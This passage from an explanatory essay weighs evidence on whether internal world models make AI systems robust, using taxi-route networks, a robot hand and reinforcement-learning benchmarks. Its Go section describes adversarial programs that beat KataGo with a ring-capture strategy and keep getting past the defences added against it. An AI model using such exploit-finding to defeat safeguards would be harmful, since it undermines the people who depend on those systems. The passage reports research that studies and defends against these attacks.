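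The extra objective in the last row trained the network to predict its own next internal state as well as the next direction. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) introduced this method and reports better planning and more compact internal representations. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) trained networks to predict several directions at once and found that their maps became more consistent and they became more robust to detours. These results fit the hypothesis, but each method may have improved robustness in some other way. In the table, the extra objective raised the accuracy of predicted intersections by 13 points but the share of completed rides by only one point.

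The ranking of the maps depends on the test. Beckmann and colleagues also artificially activated the pattern for an intersection, gave the network a move and checked whether the pattern for the next intersection grew. The correct pattern was among the five that grew most for 93.5 per cent of streets in the larger network, 39.7 per cent in the smaller one and 17.5 per cent in the one with the extra objective. By this test, the network with the extra objective had the worst map, although it was the most robust of the three.

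### Go programs and an unusual strategy

In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid, and capture a group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, which was then the strongest publicly available Go program.

The researchers' first attacking program got KataGo to pass too early. After they added a rule to prevent this, a second program learned to get KataGo to build a ring of stones, then captured the whole ring. The second program won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against KataGo, which was set to play far above the level of the best human players. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99 per cent for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before the capture.

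The attacker loses to human amateurs. One member of the team, an expert player, learned the trick from the attacker's games and, without computer help, won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server.

KataGo has an internal model. It looks ahead by simulating moves under the rules of Go, so it can predict exactly how a move will change the board. But a neural network chooses which moves to simulate and estimates who is winning, and that network misjudged rings of stones. KataGo also learned by playing against copies of itself, which had no reason to try this strategy. Its environment includes its opponent, and it had a much better model of the board than of an unusual opponent.

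More simulation made KataGo a little more robust. The attacker won 97.3 per cent of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, 82 per cent at a million and 72 per cent at ten million (the last two figures come from only 50 games each). The network was the same throughout, so the improvement came from using the model more. But examining ten million positions takes over an hour per move even on a powerful home computer, so this would be no use to a system that is short of time.

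KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its practice games from positions with rings. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others:

- The extra practice stopped the original attacker completely. After further training, which took 8 per cent as much computing as the defence, the attacker won 92 per cent of games.
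- Nine rounds of training a defender and an attacker against each other produced a KataGo that nearly always beat the earlier attackers. A new attacker won 81 per cent of games when this KataGo examined 512 positions per move, but only 4 per cent at 4,096. Another attacker still won 42 per cent at 65,536.
- A program built on a different kind of neural network, a vision transformer, lost 78 per cent of games to an attacker adapted to it.

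The defences made attacks harder but, as of 2024, none stopped newly trained attackers. Most of the successful attacks still used rings, in variations that make little difference to a human player. This is good evidence for the premise about memorised responses, because each defence added situations to the list and attackers kept finding similar ones that were not on it.

However, these attackers were deliberately searching for failures, whereas problems such as a dusty scanner or a power cut happen by chance. People had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before them. A system can therefore have a serious gap in its knowledge and still cope for years with everything that happens by chance. The results also don't show that a Go program with a better internal model would have resisted the attacks, because nobody had one to compare.

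### A robot hand trained in varied simulations

A robot hand built at OpenAI seems at first to be a counterexample to the hypothesis. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) trained the hand's software entirely in simulation, and it then worked on a real hand. Their method, automatic domain randomization, kept changing the simulated environment and widened the range of changes as training went on. They did not give the network that chose the movements an explicit model to plan with. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) lists domain randomization among the "model-free" ways to make a system robust.

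The network did have a memory, though, and Akkaya and colleagues report clear signs of "emergent meta-learning", meaning that it adapted to its circumstances during use without being explicitly programmed to. If a network's behaviour adapts while its weights stay fixed, the information behind the adaptation has to be in its memory. This is the main reason to think that the memory encoded something about the particular hand and cube.

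Varied training makes it useful for a network to store such information. Suppose the hospital robot tows carts of between 20 and 60 kilograms and should accelerate each at 0.5 metres per second squared. Because force equals mass times acceleration, it needs between 10 and 30 newtons. A robot without a memory might always use 20 newtons, which is twice the right force for the lightest cart and two-thirds of the right force for the heaviest. A robot with a memory can try 12 newtons, observe an acceleration of 0.3, infer a mass of 12/0.3 = 40 kilograms and switch to 20 newtons. If every cart in training had weighed 40 kilograms, the robot would not have needed to infer the mass. Zhu argues more generally that past observations help a system identify the rules by which an unfamiliar environment changes, even when the system can see the environment's full state.

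The hand is evidence that a system can be robust without engineers building a model into it. Training seems to have produced at least part of a model, though, so the hand isn't an example of robustness without one. This agrees with the theorems, which imply that a system able to cope with enough variation must have acquired information about its environment.

It is less clear how much of a model the memory contained. The towing robot could do nearly as well by pushing harder whenever a cart lagged, which requires only a running sum like the heating controller's. An investigator could distinguish a running sum from an estimate of mass by altering the memory to indicate a heavier cart. A robot with an estimate of mass should then brake earlier as well as push harder, even if it had not used braking to form the estimate.

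Much of the relevant knowledge was also in the simulator, which engineers wrote. They decided what could vary, much as the hospital robot's engineers decide which rules it needs. Randomization covers far more cases than anyone could list, but it isn't guaranteed to prepare a system for a kind of change that the simulator can't produce.

### Agents with and without explicit models

The robot hand learned by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts its behaviour according to the rewards it receives. Some reinforcement-learning agents learn an explicit model of how their environment changes, and others learn only which actions work, so the field should be a good one for comparing the two.

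Whether an internal model helps should depend on the kind of change the system faces. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes four kinds in a simple grid world: the agent starts somewhere new, stationary obstacles begin to move, the rewards change, or the agent's view shifts by one square. The hospital robot would face the last kind if somebody knocked its scanner out of alignment.

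When only the starting point or the rewards change, a correct transition model remains correct, and the robot can immediately use it to make a new plan. If the obstacles begin to move, the model is wrong, and a robot that relies on it may do worse than one without a model, as happened with the filter that kept adding a metre a second while the wheels were spinning. The three agents in that study, DQN, A2C and PPO, are all standard model-free methods, so it can't test this reasoning.

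The broadest recent comparison is *RobustRLlib* (2026), which tested 20 algorithms, six standard and 14 designed for robustness, under 220 kinds and degrees of disturbance. The robust algorithms did better on average at every level of disturbance, although both groups got worse as it increased. Methods that "explicitly model dynamics shifts" did best when the environment's dynamics changed.

That phrase covers two very different methods, so it supports the hypothesis less directly than it suggests. One group, which includes an algorithm called DR-SAC, disturbs the simulator during training so that its agents practise under varied dynamics, as the robot hand did. These agents don't need an explicit model. The other group, which includes FWM, learns a model of the dynamics from recorded data and trains the agent on experience that the model generates. The model could provide this practice even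 if the agent never consulted it afterwards. Both successes show that varied practice helps, which is not in dispute.

Differences in ordinary skill also complicate the comparison, since *RobustRLlib* finds that robustness depends partly on the underlying algorithm. If one agent's score falls from 90 to 72 under disturbance and another's falls from 70 to 63, the first still scores higher but has lost 20 per cent of its performance, compared with 10 per cent for the second. To test whether better internal models make agents more robust, researchers would first need to match the agents on ordinary performance.

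An explicit model may also be accurate only where it was trained. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) took models that had learned how agents move around a room and changed the room without training them further. How accurate their predictions remained depended strongly on the change. Flipping the room left to right should be easy for a model that has learned how agents move, because the same movements remain possible. Adding unfamiliar space is a harder test, and shows whether the model has learned rules that carry over or only the layout of one room. Sorting systems only by whether they have a model is therefore too crude for these comparisons, because a model that covers only the training room is just as limited as a list of memorised responses.

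### Changing the model and leaving the rest alone

Nearly all these comparisons are correlational. Varied training can give a system both a better internal model and practice at recovering from disturbances. Systems with better models would then be more robust even if the models themselves made no difference.

A better comparison would keep the training data fixed. Researchers could train 50 taxi networks that differed only in their random seeds, as D'Amour and colleagues did with image networks, and check whether those with better maps coped better with detours. Beckmann and colleagues instead followed one network through its training, and found that its robustness to detours improved along with its ability to identify intersections. This is not enough, because almost everything about a network improves as it learns.

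A better design alters the internal model directly and then measures robustness. Such experiments appear to be very rare, but Beckmann and colleagues ran one. After every move, they strengthened the pattern for the taxi's true position in the larger random-walk network. The share of rides completed despite detours rose from 63.1 to 71.9 per cent, which eliminated about a quarter of the failures. In the test with longer trips, the share of rides with an illegal move fell from 8.5 to 2.7 per cent. When they instead strengthened the pattern for a wrong intersection, the network often chose a move that was legal there but illegal at the taxi's real position.

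This is good evidence that an accurate record of the current state makes a system more robust. But the researchers worked out the taxi's true position themselves and gave it to the network. They left the network's map of the streets unchanged, so the experiment doesn't show how much the map contributes. Giving the true position to the shortest-route network would help to answer that. If that network still failed after almost every detour, losing track of the taxi's position could not be the whole explanation.

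The Go research contains another test of this kind, although Wang and colleagues didn't present it as one. Their first attacker, which tricked KataGo into passing, trained only against a version of KataGo that didn't look ahead, and won 99.9 per cent of its games against that version. The researchers then let KataGo look ahead slightly, by examining eight positions per move. The attacker chose its moves by simulating KataGo's replies. It won 15 per cent of games when the simulation left out KataGo's look-ahead, and 88 per cent when the simulation was exact.

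Both versions of the attacker used the same trained network, and they should play almost identically against a KataGo that doesn't look ahead. They differed in how accurately they modelled the changed opponent, so this is very close to the comparison needed to test the hypothesis. The case is narrow, though. The researchers supplied the exact model, using it took eight times as much computation, and 15 per cent is still better than complete failure.

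The better model also didn't help every attacker. The attacker that used rings had trained against versions of KataGo that looked ahead, and exact simulation didn't improve its results against opponents that examined up to 128 positions per move. It already won so often with the simpler model that it had little room to improve.
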